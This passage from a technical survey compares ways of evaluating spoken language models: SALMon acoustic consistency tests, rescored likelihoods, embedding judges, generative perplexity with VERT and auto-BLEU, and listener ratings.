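To make a speaker pair, Maimon and colleagues take recordings of two people reading the same sentence, such as "The train leaves at noon". A forced aligner, which matches a transcript to the audio, finds where each word begins. The natural recording is the first person reading the whole sentence. In the altered recording, the first person says "The train leaves" and the second says "at noon".

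The other consistency tasks follow the same plan. The room task uses room impulse responses, which capture how a space echoes a short, sharp sound. Software can apply one to a studio recording to make the speaker sound as if they were in that space.

| Task | Speech | What changes partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 105 readers | Another person takes over |
| Gender | 104 readers | A person of the other gender takes over |
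| Sentiment | 4 speakers | The delivery switches between happy, sad and whispered |
| Background, random | 1 reader with added noise | A different noise, chosen at random, replaces the first |
| Background, same class | 1 reader with added noise | A similar noise replaces the first, such as one siren after another |
| Room | 1 reader in 5 simulated spaces | The echo becomes that of another space |

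For the alignment tasks, GPT-4 wrote sentences that people might say on hearing a certain sound or in a certain mood, and a speech synthesizer read them. For the sentence "I love the smooth sound of a piano", the natural recording includes piano music, and the spoiled one might include construction noise. In the sentiment version, the synthesizer reads each sentence in a cheerful voice and a sad voice, and the natural recording is the one whose tone fits the words. The team removed unclear items by hand, because a synthetic voice meant to be cheerful can sound stressed, and one meant to be sad can sound touched.

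Most recordings last between four and eight seconds. Scores differ in steps of half a percentage point, which implies about 200 pairs per task. With that many pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57%.

### The 2024 results

Maimon and colleagues tested people on 20 pairs from each task, with at least three annotators per pair. They asked which recording was more likely, without saying what had been changed. The table compares these results with those of the main models. pGSLM is a version of GSLM that also models how long each sound lasts and how its pitch changes. Spirit-LM mixes text with HuBERT tokens, and its expressive version adds tokens for pitch and style.

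| Task | TWIST-350M | TWIST-7B | pGSLM | Spirit-LM, expressive | Cascade | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 59.0 | 61.5 | 40.5 | 73.5 | 53.5 | 97.2 |
| Speaker | 69.5 | 71.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 52.2 | 91.5 |
| Gender | 68.0 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 98.6 |
| Background, same class | 54.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 83.1 |
| Background, random | 61.5 | 60.5 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 50.5 | 88.7 |
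| Room | 59.0 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 94.4 |
| Sentiment alignment | 51.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 93.3 |
| Background alignment | 56.5 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 95.8 |

The cascade is close to 50% throughout. This is as it should be, since the transcripts of the two recordings ought to be identical.

Making TWIST twenty times larger raised its average on the consistency tasks only from 61.8% to 63.3%. pGSLM beat the largest TWIST by 18.5 points on gender, although *Flow-SLM* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2025) reports that pGSLM has only about 151 million parameters. Men's and women's voices differ in pitch, which pGSLM represents explicitly. TWIST still got about 70% on the speaker and gender tasks, so HuBERT tokens must retain some information about the voice, although they mostly encode the words.

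The highest of the sixteen alignment scores from eight speech language models was 59.5%. This is weak evidence of ability, because one of sixteen scores could easily be that high by luck.

Later models improved on consistency but hardly at all on alignment. Llama-Mimi (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) is a text model retrained on 240,000 hours of speech. It reads tokens from four of Mimi's codebooks as a single stream of 50 tokens per second. The 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 79.0% on sentiment consistency and 92.0% on room consistency, but 48.5% on sentiment alignment and 53.5% on background alignment. The smallest Flow-SLM scored 60.0% on sentiment alignment, and two larger versions scored 57.0%. Alignment requires more than consistency because a model can detect that a voice has turned sad by comparing one moment with the next, but it has to understand the words as well to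 detect that a sad voice doesn't suit good news.

### Tokens matter more than size

The flat TWIST results could have been specific to HuBERT tokens, which discard much of what SALMon tests. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, repeated the comparison with tokens that keep more of the sound. Their SODA models learn from text and all eight of Mimi's usual codebooks. Between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, the share of words SODA got wrong when transcribing speech fell from 28.1% to 5.0%, but its SALMon average rose only from 70.0% to 70.4%. Manakul and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the tokens, the quality of the data or both.

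Their average appears to include the two alignment tasks, because the 73.6% they list for Llama-Mimi is the mean of seven published scores, two of them for alignment. Their average therefore can't be compared directly with averages over the consistency tasks alone. If SODA is also near chance on alignment, its consistency average would be about 78%.

Changing the tokens had a larger effect than changing the model size. A model that Manakul and colleagues trained only on Mimi's first codebook, which mostly carries the words, scored 67.3% on SALMon and 58.6% on sBLIMP. Adding the acoustic codebooks raised SALMon to 70.1% but lowered sBLIMP to 50.9%, close to chance.

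Sugiura and colleagues found the same trade-off without changing the tokens. They retrained Llama-Mimi so that errors on the first codebook counted a hundred times as much as before. Its score on Topic StoryCloze rose from 64.0% to 68.4%, but speaker consistency fell from 85.0% to 71.5% and room consistency from 92.0% to 74.0%.

### Looking where the sound changes

All these results use the likelihood averaged over the whole recording. Hsu and colleagues argue that averaging hides the signal SALMon is meant to detect. They plotted Llama-Mimi's negative log-likelihood (NLL) over time and found that it jumps just after the sound changes and soon settles again. A six-second recording is 300 tokens long for Llama-Mimi, and the half second after the change covers only 25 of them, so a small difference in how predictable the other tokens are can outweigh the jump.

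They propose three alternatives. Write ℓ_t for the NLL of token t alone, before any averaging.

The windowed version slides a window of δ tokens along the recording, averages ℓ_t inside it, and keeps the worst average:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{windowed}} = \max_i\ \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{t=i}^{i+\delta-1}\ell_t$$

The localized version uses the fact that both recordings of a consistency pair begin identically. It averages over a single window that starts at t_p, the point where they diverge:

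$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{localized}} = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{t=t_p}^{t_p+\delta-1}\ell_t$$

The normalized version asks how much the shared opening helps the model to predict what follows. It subtracts the NLL that each token would have if the model had never heard the opening:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\sum_{t=t_p}^{t_p+\Delta-1}\Big(\ell_t + \log p(x_t \mid x_{t_p},\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

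Here Δ covers either the whole continuation or only its first δ tokens. The second option gives a version that is both localized and normalized. Hsu and colleagues set δ to half a second, so the number of tokens in the window depends on the tokenizer.

In an invented example, two recordings begin with the same four tokens, each with an NLL of 2. Six more tokens follow in each recording, and in the spliced one they come from a second speaker whose voice is easy for the model to predict.

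| NLL of each token after the opening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, having heard the opening | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural, without the opening | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Spliced, having heard the opening | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spliced, without the opening | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a window of two tokens, the measures come out as follows. The model passes if the natural recording has the lower value.

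| Measure | Natural | Spliced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 26 / 10 = 2.6 | 25 / 10 = 2.5 | Fail |
| Windowed | 3.0 | 4.5 | Pass |
| Localized | 3.0 | 4.5 | Pass |
| Normalized | (18 − 22) / 6 ≈ −0.67 | (17 − 15) / 6 ≈ 0.33 | Pass |
| Localized and normalized | (6 − 8) / 2 = −1 | (9 − 7) / 2 = 1 | Pass |

The opening makes the natural ending easier to predict and the spliced ending harder, and normalization detects this difference even over all six tokens. The windowed version fails more easily, because if the shared opening contained a rare word whose two tokens averaged 6, both recordings would score 6 and tie.

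The windowed version can be used without knowing where the change is. It is the only new measure that works on alignment pairs, because the two recordings in a pair have no shared opening. It didn't help much, as every model that Hsu and colleagues tested stayed at about 60% or below on alignment.

### New scores for the same models

The next table averages Hsu and colleagues' results over the six consistency tasks. Flow-SLM predicts Mimi's first codebook and generates the finer detail by a method that gives no explicit likelihood, so its score here uses only the first-codebook tokens. TASTE uses tokens aligned with written words and adds a fixed description of the speaker when it produces sound.

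| Model | Tokens | Whole recording | Windowed | Localized | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | HuBERT | 50.3 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 49.9 |
| TWIST-1.3B | HuBERT | 62.3 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 65.0 |
| pGSLM | HuBERT, duration, pitch | 64.7 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Spirit-LM, expressive | HuBERT, pitch, style, text | 68.8 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| TASTE | aligned with text | 57.5 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
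| Flow-SLM-1B | Mimi | 72.1 | 67.9 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama-Mimi-1.3B | Mimi | 80.9 | 80.1 | 92.1 | 90.4 |

Normalization raises Llama-Mimi's score from 80.92% to 90.42%, compared with a human average of about 92%. The HuBERT-based models' scores mostly fall with the windowed and localized versions, but normalization over the whole continuation raises the scores of all three sizes of TWIST. Hsu and colleagues say their methods consistently lower the HuBERT-based models' scores, except for pGSLM, but their own task scores for whole-continuation normalization don't support this.

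To explain the contrast, Hsu and colleagues measured how much each type of token contributes to the score. They computed accuracy with every combination of token types and averaged the gain from adding each one, which is called its Shapley value. For Llama-Mimi under the whole-recording score, the first codebook contributes only 4.4 of the 31 points above chance, and the other three contribute the rest. For the expressive Spirit-LM, HuBERT tokens contribute 9.6 points, slightly more than the pitch tokens. Their contribution stays at 9.6 when the score is restricted to the half second after the change, and falls to 7.6 when the score is normalized over the whole continuation. Hsu and colleagues take this to mean that HuBERT tokens carry information about the voice that is spread over the whole recording and hard to separate from the words. A model can use such information to judge a finished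 recording, but while it is speaking it doesn't yet have the later sounds.

Under the whole-recording score, Hsu and colleagues report 69.0% on gender and 56.0% on sentiment for pGSLM, whereas Maimon and colleagues reported 88.5% and 40.5%. TWIST's scores hardly differ between the two papers. The two teams may have combined pGSLM's three streams differently. Hsu and colleagues put all the streams into one sequence and weight every token equally, while Maimon and colleagues let the method of computing the likelihood vary by model. If that explains the gap, the way of combining streams changed the gender score by almost 20 points, twice as much as normalization changed Llama-Mimi's average.

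Hsu and colleagues calculate that normalization closes 84% of the gap between Llama-Mimi and human listeners, and the localized score closes nearly all of it. Both scores help the model by starting from the exact point where the recordings diverge, but nobody told the listeners where to listen. The human average also comes from only 20 pairs per task.

The join between recordings may also affect the results. The natural speaker and sentiment recordings are continuous, while the spoiled ones are made of two pieces, so a score that concentrates on the half second after the join may partly reflect the edit. Joining two readings of a sentence by the same speaker in the same mood would be a useful control.

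### What listeners heard

A higher score is an improvement only if it better reflects what the model can do. Hsu and colleagues therefore had models continue the openings of SALMon recordings. They collected 50 continuations from each of nine sources, and five people rated each of the 450 clips from 1 to 5. The raters judged how closely one feature, such as the speaker or the background, matched the original, rather than overall quality. A clip without that feature, such as a silent one, got a 1.

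They also scored the continuations with their embedding-model judge, which measures how close two recordings are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If E is the embedding model, G the generated continuation, P the natural ending and N the spoiled one, the continuation passes when

$$\cos(E(G), E(P)) > \cos(E(G), E(N))$$

No single embedding model was best at everything, so Hsu and colleagues chose TitaNet, a speaker-recognition model, for sentiment, speaker and gender, and models trained on general audio for background sound and room acoustics. On pairs with known answers, each chosen model was more accurate than people. The lowest accuracy was 86.5%, for backgrounds of the same class, where people scored 83.1%.

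| Model | Likelihood, whole recording | Judge's pass rate | Listeners, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 50.3 | 54.8 | 1.86 |
| TWIST-1.3B | 62.3 | 54.6 | 2.03 |
| pGSLM | 64.7 | 51.5 | 1.71 |
| Spirit-LM, expressive | 68.8 | 58.4 | 2.01 |
| TASTE | 57.5 | 78.1 | 3.03 |
| Flow-SLM-1B | 72.1 | 88.3 | 3.26 |
| Llama-Mimi-1.3B | 80.9 | 87.9 | 3.29 |

pGSLM and TASTE show how far likelihood can be from what people hear. pGSLM has a better likelihood score than TASTE but the lowest rating from listeners. Its speech tokens carry enough information to detect a change of speaker, but that information doesn't survive the conversion back to sound. When Hsu and colleagues encoded real recordings with pGSLM's tokens and decoded them again, without asking the model to predict anything, the judge's pass rate for gender was only 58%. TASTE has the opposite profile. Its likelihoods say little about the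 voice, but its synthesizer receives a description of the speaker and copies it well, so listeners gave it 4.37 for speaker match.

Even the best models handle background sound poorly. Llama-Mimi scored 4.14 for matching the speaker but only about 2.2 on each of the two background tasks. The top overall ratings, 3.29 for Llama-Mimi and 3.26 for Flow-SLM, are too close to rank the two models because each average comes from 50 clips.

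### Whether the new scores agree better with listeners

Hsu and colleagues compared each measure with the ratings using the Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores and ratings lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Kendall's τ depends only on order. It is the share of model pairs that the scores and ratings rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They calculated τ for seven models within each task and averaged it over the six tasks.

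| Measure | Pearson | Average τ | τ for speaker | τ for gender | τ for room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 0.62 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.714 |
| Windowed | – | 0.502 | 0.429 | 0.238 | 0.619 |
| Localized | 0.72 | 0.400 | 0.048 | 0.195 | 0.333 |
| Normalized | 0.73 | 0.480 | 0.451 | 0.048 | 0.714 |
| Localized and normalized | – | 0.277 | −0.048 | −0.098 | 0.524 |
| Embedding judge | 0.81 | 0.674 | 0.878 | 0.524 | 0.429 |

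Normalization clearly improves the Pearson correlation, and the judge improves it more. The judge also ranks the models much more accurately, but normalization hardly improves the ranking. It raises the average τ from 0.444 to 0.480, which amounts to about two more pairs in the right order out of 126 (seven models make 21 pairs on each of the six tasks). The localized version ranks models less accurately than the ordinary score, and combining it with normalization lowers the average τ to 0.277. For speaker and gender, the combined score has no useful relation to the listeners' ranking.

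The two statistics can disagree because the models form two groups, with most of the HuBERT-based models near the bottom of the ratings and the Mimi-based ones at the top. A measure that separates the groups more widely can have a higher Pearson correlation even if it loses accuracy in ranking models within each group, which matters when choosing between two similar models.

The judge is the best of these measures overall, but its τ for rooms is 0.429, well below the 0.714 of the ordinary likelihood score. Its Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of raw values, is 0.70, compared with 0.74 for normalized likelihood. It also takes more computation, since each model has to generate audio.

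Among the likelihood measures, Hsu and colleagues recommend normalization. For models such as TASTE, whose likelihoods don't reflect the sound they produce, they recommend the judge. They note that their methods inherit the limits of SALMon, which never combines changes, for example by switching speakers against a noisy background. They confine their argument to acoustic consistency, and think whole-sequence perplexity "very likely remains" the most appropriate choice for meaning. This is plausible, because a story's ending can depend on a word from several sentences earlier, which a half-second window would miss. Their results therefore don't justify rescoring StoryCloze.

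### Likelihood as a measure of quality

The idea that likelihood reflects how good speech sounds is older than SALMon. *SpeechLMScore* (2022) proposes grading a recording from any source by the average log-probability that a speech model assigns to its tokens. The paper compares these grades with mean opinion scores from a public collection of rated speech. Unlike SALMon, it keeps the model fixed and varies the recordings.

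Later evidence suggests that such a grade largely measures whether the speech is intelligible. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) compares several likelihood measures with the phoneme error rate, the share of speech sounds that a recognizer gets wrong. With TWIST as the fixed model, the correlation was 0.63 for noisy recordings and 0.71 for speech that another system had generated from silent video of people's lips. UTMOSv2, which predicts how natural listeners would find a recording, had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.29. Speech can sound natural and still be gibberish, and likelihood detects this better than UTMOSv2 does. Likelihood is therefore useful for checking intelligibility, which SALMon doesn't test, but these results don't show that it tracks the voice or the mood.

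The results in *StreamAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging for using likelihood to predict how a model will sound. The paper reports acoustic likelihood scores and listeners' ratings for the same six models. The acoustic score averages SALMon's sentiment, speaker and gender tasks with the paper's own test, in which half of the spoiled recording suddenly becomes much quieter.

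| Model | Acoustic likelihood score | Listeners, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit-LM, expressive | 72.1 | 2.88 |
| StreamAlign-SLM | 69.1 | 4.00 |
| TWIST-7B | 66.0 | 3.35 |
| TWIST-1.3B | 65.0 | 3.19 |
| Spirit-LM | 63.1 | 3.00 |
| TASLM | 61.9 | 3.47 |

The expressive Spirit-LM has the best likelihood score and the worst listener rating, and across all six models the two measures are practically uncorrelated. Six models are too few to establish whether the measures are related, and the listeners were judging something different from what the likelihood tasks test. Kim and colleagues asked them to rate how natural the continuation sounded and how well it kept the rhythm and intonation of the opening, but to ignore any change of speaker, which two of the four likelihood tasks test.

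## Scoring free continuations: the GSLM measures

Likelihood tests don't require a model to generate speech. To evaluate what a pure speech model generates on its own, Lakhotia and colleagues gave GSLM the start of a recording, had it continue, and scored the words in the continuation. Most later evaluations of continuations use some version of this method.

### From prompt to perplexity

The model receives three seconds of an audiobook recording, encoded as speech tokens. It samples further tokens, and a synthesizer turns them into sound. A speech recognizer transcribes the sound, and a text model trained on news articles computes the perplexity of the transcript. In a second version of the test, the model gets no prompt.

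Later researchers kept the same steps but changed the prompts, the speech recognizer and the scoring model. *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) took prompts from the spoken StoryCloze recordings, transcribed the continuations with Whisper and scored the transcripts with Llama-3.2-1B, a small text model from Meta. Several teams also moved the end of the prompt to the nearest word boundary, because a cut at exactly three seconds often splits a word and causes recognition errors on the remainder.

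Generative perplexity depends heavily on the choice of text model. Real text scored 154.5 with the news model used by Lakhotia and colleagues. Real continuations scored about 55 with Llama-3.2-1B in the evaluation of GSLM2, where the text model was also given the prompt. *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (Park, Salazar and colleagues, 2025) reports a log perplexity of 5.63 for real continuations with Gemma-2B, which is a perplexity of about 279. A score of 150 could therefore be excellent or poor, and interpreting it requires the score of real speech in the same set-up.

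### Why low temperature flatters a model

When a language model generates, a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often it picks a less likely token. If the model gives token i the probability p(i), it samples from

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks the most likely token more often. At τ = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so it picks the less likely tokens more often.

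Lakhotia and colleagues describe four temperature zones. At 0.3, their model stuttered, with output such as "the property the property the property". At 0.7, it produced whole sentences but on very few topics, including the notice that volunteers read at the start of a public-domain audiobook. Around 1.0, the output was varied and fairly coherent, and at 1.5 it was babble.

The stuttering gets an excellent perplexity because, once a phrase has occurred twice, a text model gives the next repetition a high probability. In an invented example, a text model gives each word of an ordinary 20-word sentence a probability of 1/200, so the perplexity is 200. A stuttering model produces five such words and then repeats them three times, and the text model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.8. The average NLL is (5 × ln 200 + 15 × ln 1.25) / 20 ≈ 1.49, so the perplexity is about 4.4.

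### Self-BLEU, auto-BLEU and VERT

A perplexity therefore needs a measure of diversity beside it. Text researchers already had one, self-BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of the short word sequences in a text also occur in one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU takes a set S of outputs from one model and compares each output s with all the others:

$$\text{self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BLEU}\big(s,\ S \setminus \{s\}\big)$$

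A high score is bad on this measure, and a model that recites the same audiobook notice every time gets one. Published values are hard to compare. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports very significant differences between papers' implementations. The original code may have compared each output with itself as well as with the others, which would raise the score sharply.

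Self-BLEU misses the stuttering. Lakhotia and colleagues found that below a certain temperature it stopped rising for some models, while the repetition inside each sentence went on increasing. They introduced auto-BLEU to measure that. For an utterance u, let NG_k(u) be the list of all its sequences of k neighbouring words. Auto-BLEU is the share of these that occur more than once:

$$\text{auto-BLEU}(u,k) = \frac{\sum_{s \in NG_k(u)} \mathbf{1}\big[s \in NG_k(u) \setminus s\big]}{|NG_k(u)|}$$

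Take the sentence "the cat saw the cat run".

| k | Sequences | Repeated | Auto-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, cat, saw, the, cat, run | the, cat, the, cat | 4/6 |
| 2 | the cat, cat saw, saw the, the cat, cat run | the cat, the cat | 2/5 |

The two-word version of the score is the geometric mean of the two rows, √(4/6 × 2/5) ≈ 0.52. Lakhotia and colleagues average this over all the utterances and then combine it with self-BLEU:

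$$\mathrm{VERT} = \sqrt{\text{self-BLEU} \times \text{auto-BLEU}}$$

If self-BLEU were 0.30, VERT would be √(0.30 × 0.52) ≈ 0.39, or 39 on their 100-point scale. The name comes from "diVERsiTy", but a higher VERT means less diversity. The original definition leaves out perplexity so that VERT and perplexity can serve as separate axes, but Arora and colleagues describe VERT as a linear combination of perplexity and auto-BLEU.

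### Comparing models at the same diversity

Comparing models at one fixed temperature would be unfair, because temperature acts on single tokens, and tokens differ in length and number between models. Lakhotia and colleagues used real text as the reference instead. They ran each model at many temperatures and plotted a curve of its VERT against its median perplexity. From this curve they read off the perplexity at the point where the model is as diverse as real text, and the VERT at the point where its perplexity equals that of real text. The area under the curve between these two points summarizes both measures, and it shrinks towards zero as the curve approaches the point for real text.

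The results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows some of them for speech generated without a prompt. CPC and wav2vec 2.0 are two other encoders that learn from raw audio. The last column gives a mean opinion score for how natural the utterances were in grammar and meaning.

| System | Perplexity at real text's diversity | VERT at real text's perplexity | Area | Listeners, 1 to 5 |
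|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 154.5 | 19.4 | – | 4.02 |
| Text model trained on transcripts | 178.4 | 21.3 | 0.18 | 3.91 |
| HuBERT, 100 units | 273.9 | 31.4 | 5.54 | 3.95 |
| HuBERT, 200 units | 289.4 | 33.0 | 7.49 | 4.01 |
| CPC, 100 units | 349.6 | 41.8 | 15.74 | 3.65 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 200 units | 538.6 | 61.1 | 61.48 | 2.64 |
| Plain spectrogram, 100 units | 1,500.1 | 95.5 | 510.26 | – |

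With a three-second prompt, the perplexity of the 100-unit HuBERT system improved to 251.2.

Listeners rated both HuBERT systems about as highly as real text, although their perplexity was far worse. The two scores come from speech generated at different temperatures. Perplexity was measured at the temperature that made a model's output as diverse as real text, usually 1.1 to 1.4. For the listening test, Lakhotia and colleagues chose the temperature at which a model's continuations of 1,000 prompts best matched the real ones, which was between 0.5 and 0.9. In a preliminary test at the higher temperature, listeners gave the 100-unit HuBERT system only 2.31.

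Even so, the measures ranked the systems much as listeners did. In absolute value, the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with perplexity, 0.87 with the area and 0.75 with VERT. The three wav2vec 2.0 systems did badly on everything, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Without them, the correlation between ratings and perplexity, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.93 for unprompted speech but only about 0.65 for prompted speech. The difference may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the prompted ratings averaged 0.61 points. In 2021, the method separated good systems from bad ones, but there was less evidence that it could separate two good ones.

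### The method in GSLM2

Higuchi and colleagues use a simpler version for GSLM2, without VERT or the area. It is a useful check on their paired scores because the continuations come from the part of the network that generates the speech, while the paired scores come from a part that doesn't.

They cut 1,024 LibriSpeech recordings at about three seconds and let each model continue for up to ten. Before the test they calibrate each model's temperature on a separate set of recordings, so that its output repeats itself as much as real continuations do. Word pairs alone were too rare a signal, because only 3.2% of the real continuations contained a repeated pair in the part they scored, the first 15 words. They therefore average single words and pairs, each relative to the real value:

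$$R(\tau) = \frac{a_1(\tau)}{2\,r_1} + \frac{a_2(\tau)}{2\,r_2}$$

Here a₁(τ) and a₂(τ) are the model's average auto-BLEU for single words and for pairs at temperature τ, and r₁ and r₂ are the same averages for real continuations. The calibrated temperature is the one at which R equals 1. Higuchi and colleagues report that the score rises with temperature, which by their formula would mean that output repeats more at higher temperatures. That contradicts their reason for calibrating, so they may have plotted the inverse. The score leaves out self-BLEU, so a model that gave every prompt the same fluent continuation would pass the calibration, though it should get a low score from the judge.

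Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, then transcribes the continuation. Llama-3.2-1B computes the transcript's perplexity given the prompt, and Prometheus 2, a text model, grades it from 1 to 5 for how coherent it is and how well it fits the prompt. The text topline continues the written prompt, so its output needs no transcription. These are the results for the models trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks or their transcripts.

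| Temperature | Topline, perplexity | GSLM2, perplexity | Topline, judge | GSLM2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (1.20 and 1.59) | 172.7 | 189.1 | 2.87 | 3.05 |
| 1.0 | 66.2 | 51.1 | 3.27 | 3.60 |
| 0.8 | 30.3 | 40.6 | 3.51 | 3.59 |

At the calibrated temperatures, the topline had better perplexity than GSLM2 but a worse score from the judge. GSLM2 produced 33% more continuations graded 4 or 5. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that token size may be responsible. A text token is often a whole word, so sampling at a high temperature can put the wrong word into a sentence. A speech token covers only a fraction of a word, and GSLM2 may keep neighbouring words more coherent, which would raise its score from the judge. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the pattern reversed with 600 hours of training although the token sizes were the same. GSLM2 then had the better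 perplexity (583.5 against 690.0), and the topline had the better score from the judge (1.88 against 1.80).

They also warn that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because only the speech models' output passes through a synthesizer and a recognizer. When they sent real recordings through the same chain, the results scored worse than the original text. That would put GSLM2 at a disadvantage, but the evidence below suggests that a recognizer can also make speech look better than it is. The gap of 0.18 points between GSLM2 and the topline is too small to show that either writes the better story.

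The lower rows of the table use temperatures closer to those people normally use with language models, and the ranking by perplexity changes twice as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.8, the topline's perplexity is 30.3, far lower than real text's 55 or so, but the judge scores it a full point below real text. Calibration removes this advantage but tests every model at a setting where it performs poorly. Neither calibrating nor using a normal temperature is clearly right, and a perplexity reported without its temperature means very little.

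### Training a model on the measure

Training a model to lower perplexity shows more directly what perplexity rewards. Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Align-SLM*, did this with the 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST. The model produced several continuations of each prompt, Whisper transcribed them, and a text model computed their perplexity. The team then trained TWIST to prefer the continuation with the lowest perplexity over the one with the highest. They never used a continuation with a high auto-BLEU as the preferred example, so that the model could not lower perplexity by repeating itself. In a second experiment, the text model Mistral chose the examples by grading how meaningful they were.

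| | Original TWIST | Trained on perplexity | Trained on Mistral's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 114.9 | 52.1 | 100.5 |
| Auto-BLEU, in percent | 2.80 | 2.58 | 2.20 |
| GPT-4o's grade, 1 to 5 | 1.82 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| sBLIMP | 56.8 | 58.9 | 58.1 |
| Topic StoryCloze | 69.7 | 67.7 | 74.2 |

Perplexity more than halved, but the judgments of GPT-4o, which was not used in training, barely changed. Grammar improved a little and the sense of topic got worse. Perplexity seems to be lower for sentences that are locally well formed, whether or not they follow from the prompt. The auto-BLEU filter worked, so repetition can't explain the result.

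Judge scores have the same weakness once a model trains on them. After more rounds of training, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 3.22 with Mistral as the judge, above the 2.89 for real continuations. GPT-4o still scored the real ones higher, at 4.25 to 3.56. Human listeners, like Mistral, rated the trained model higher, giving it 3.73 for meaningfulness and real continuations, rebuilt from speech tokens, 3.50. Lin and colleagues note that a passage from the middle of an audiobook may depend on pages the listener hasn't heard, whereas their model had learned to stay close to the prompt. A few seconds of real speech are therefore an unreliable upper limit for this kind of test.

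Perplexity and the paired tests can also rank models differently. Lee and colleagues compared HuBERT tokens with tokens that each cover about a syllable. In their larger model, with all the training data and 20,000 kinds of syllable token, the syllable tokens scored higher on sBLIMP (60.6% to 57.0%) and slightly higher on both StoryCloze tests, but their generative perplexity was worse (183 to 86). The output was limited to 30 syllable tokens or 150 HuBERT tokens to make the durations similar. However, Lee and colleagues report no measure of repetition, and each kind of token had its own synthesizer, so the HuBERT model's lower perplexity may reflect better content, more repetition, or speech that was easier to transcribe.

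### What transcription discards and repairs

A transcript leaves out the voice, the tone and the background, and it can also leave out failures. Park and colleagues found that recognizers miss long silences and voice-like noises without words. A model that says one good sentence and then hums for five seconds may get the same score as one that says only the sentence.

It is harder to notice when the recognizer silently repairs the speech model's errors. A recognizer learns which words usually follow each other, and when the sound is unclear it tends to write something sensible. Lakhotia and colleagues used a recognizer with a separate built-in language model for this test, but one without it for their intelligibility test. Higuchi and colleagues saw Whisper alter the deliberate grammatical errors in the spoken LongTail-Swap sentences. If a speech model said "the strategists analyzes", such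 a recognizer might write "the strategists analyze", and the text model would give the speech model a better score than its grammar deserved.

*Are These Even Words?* incidentally tests this. It pairs the text model GPT-2 with two speech recognizers, QuartzNet and the more capable Parakeet, and checks how well the perplexity of the transcripts tracks actual errors in the speech.

| Correlation with | QuartzNet | Parakeet |
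|---|---|---|
| Phoneme errors, noisy recordings | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Phoneme errors, speech generated from silent video | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Word errors by human transcribers, speech generated from silent video | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The better recognizer gives the worse measure in every row. *Are These Even Words?* attributes this to Parakeet's robustness, which produces more coherent text for GPT-2 to score. If that is right, switching to a newer recognizer can make generative perplexity less sensitive to garbled speech, and scores from different years will differ for that reason alone.

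The paper mainly studies gibberish, meaning fluent speech sounds that form no words. The gibberish came from a generator that was given a voice to imitate but no content to speak. DistillMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings of sound quality, consistently gave this speech good scores. TWIST's likelihoods and the perplexity of transcripts best distinguished it from real talks. Automatic transcription can correct single words more easily than it can produce a whole sensible passage from gibberish, so transcript perplexity remains useful for detecting complete nonsense.

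### Sound quality, speaker and mood

Other automatic measures work on the sound itself. The most common is a mean opinion score predicted by a network trained on recordings that people have rated. MOSnet, UTMOS and DistillMOS are such networks. They are easy to run, but their scores barely reflect what is said. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, MOSnet scored continuations from the original 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST at 3.99 and real continuations at 4.02, while GPT-4o scored the transcripts at 1.82 and 4.25.

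Predicted scores may not drop when speech loses words or meaning. Higuchi and colleagues encoded real recordings as tokens and rebuilt the audio from them, without using a language model. Tokens from one layer of GSLM2's encoder and tokens from its predecessor both scored about 3.0 with UTMOS, but a speech recognizer got 3.35% of the words wrong with the first and 1.91% with the second. With all six of GSLM2's streams, the audio scored 3.49 and the recognizer got 2.00% of the words wrong, compared with 4.15 and 1.11% for the original recordings.

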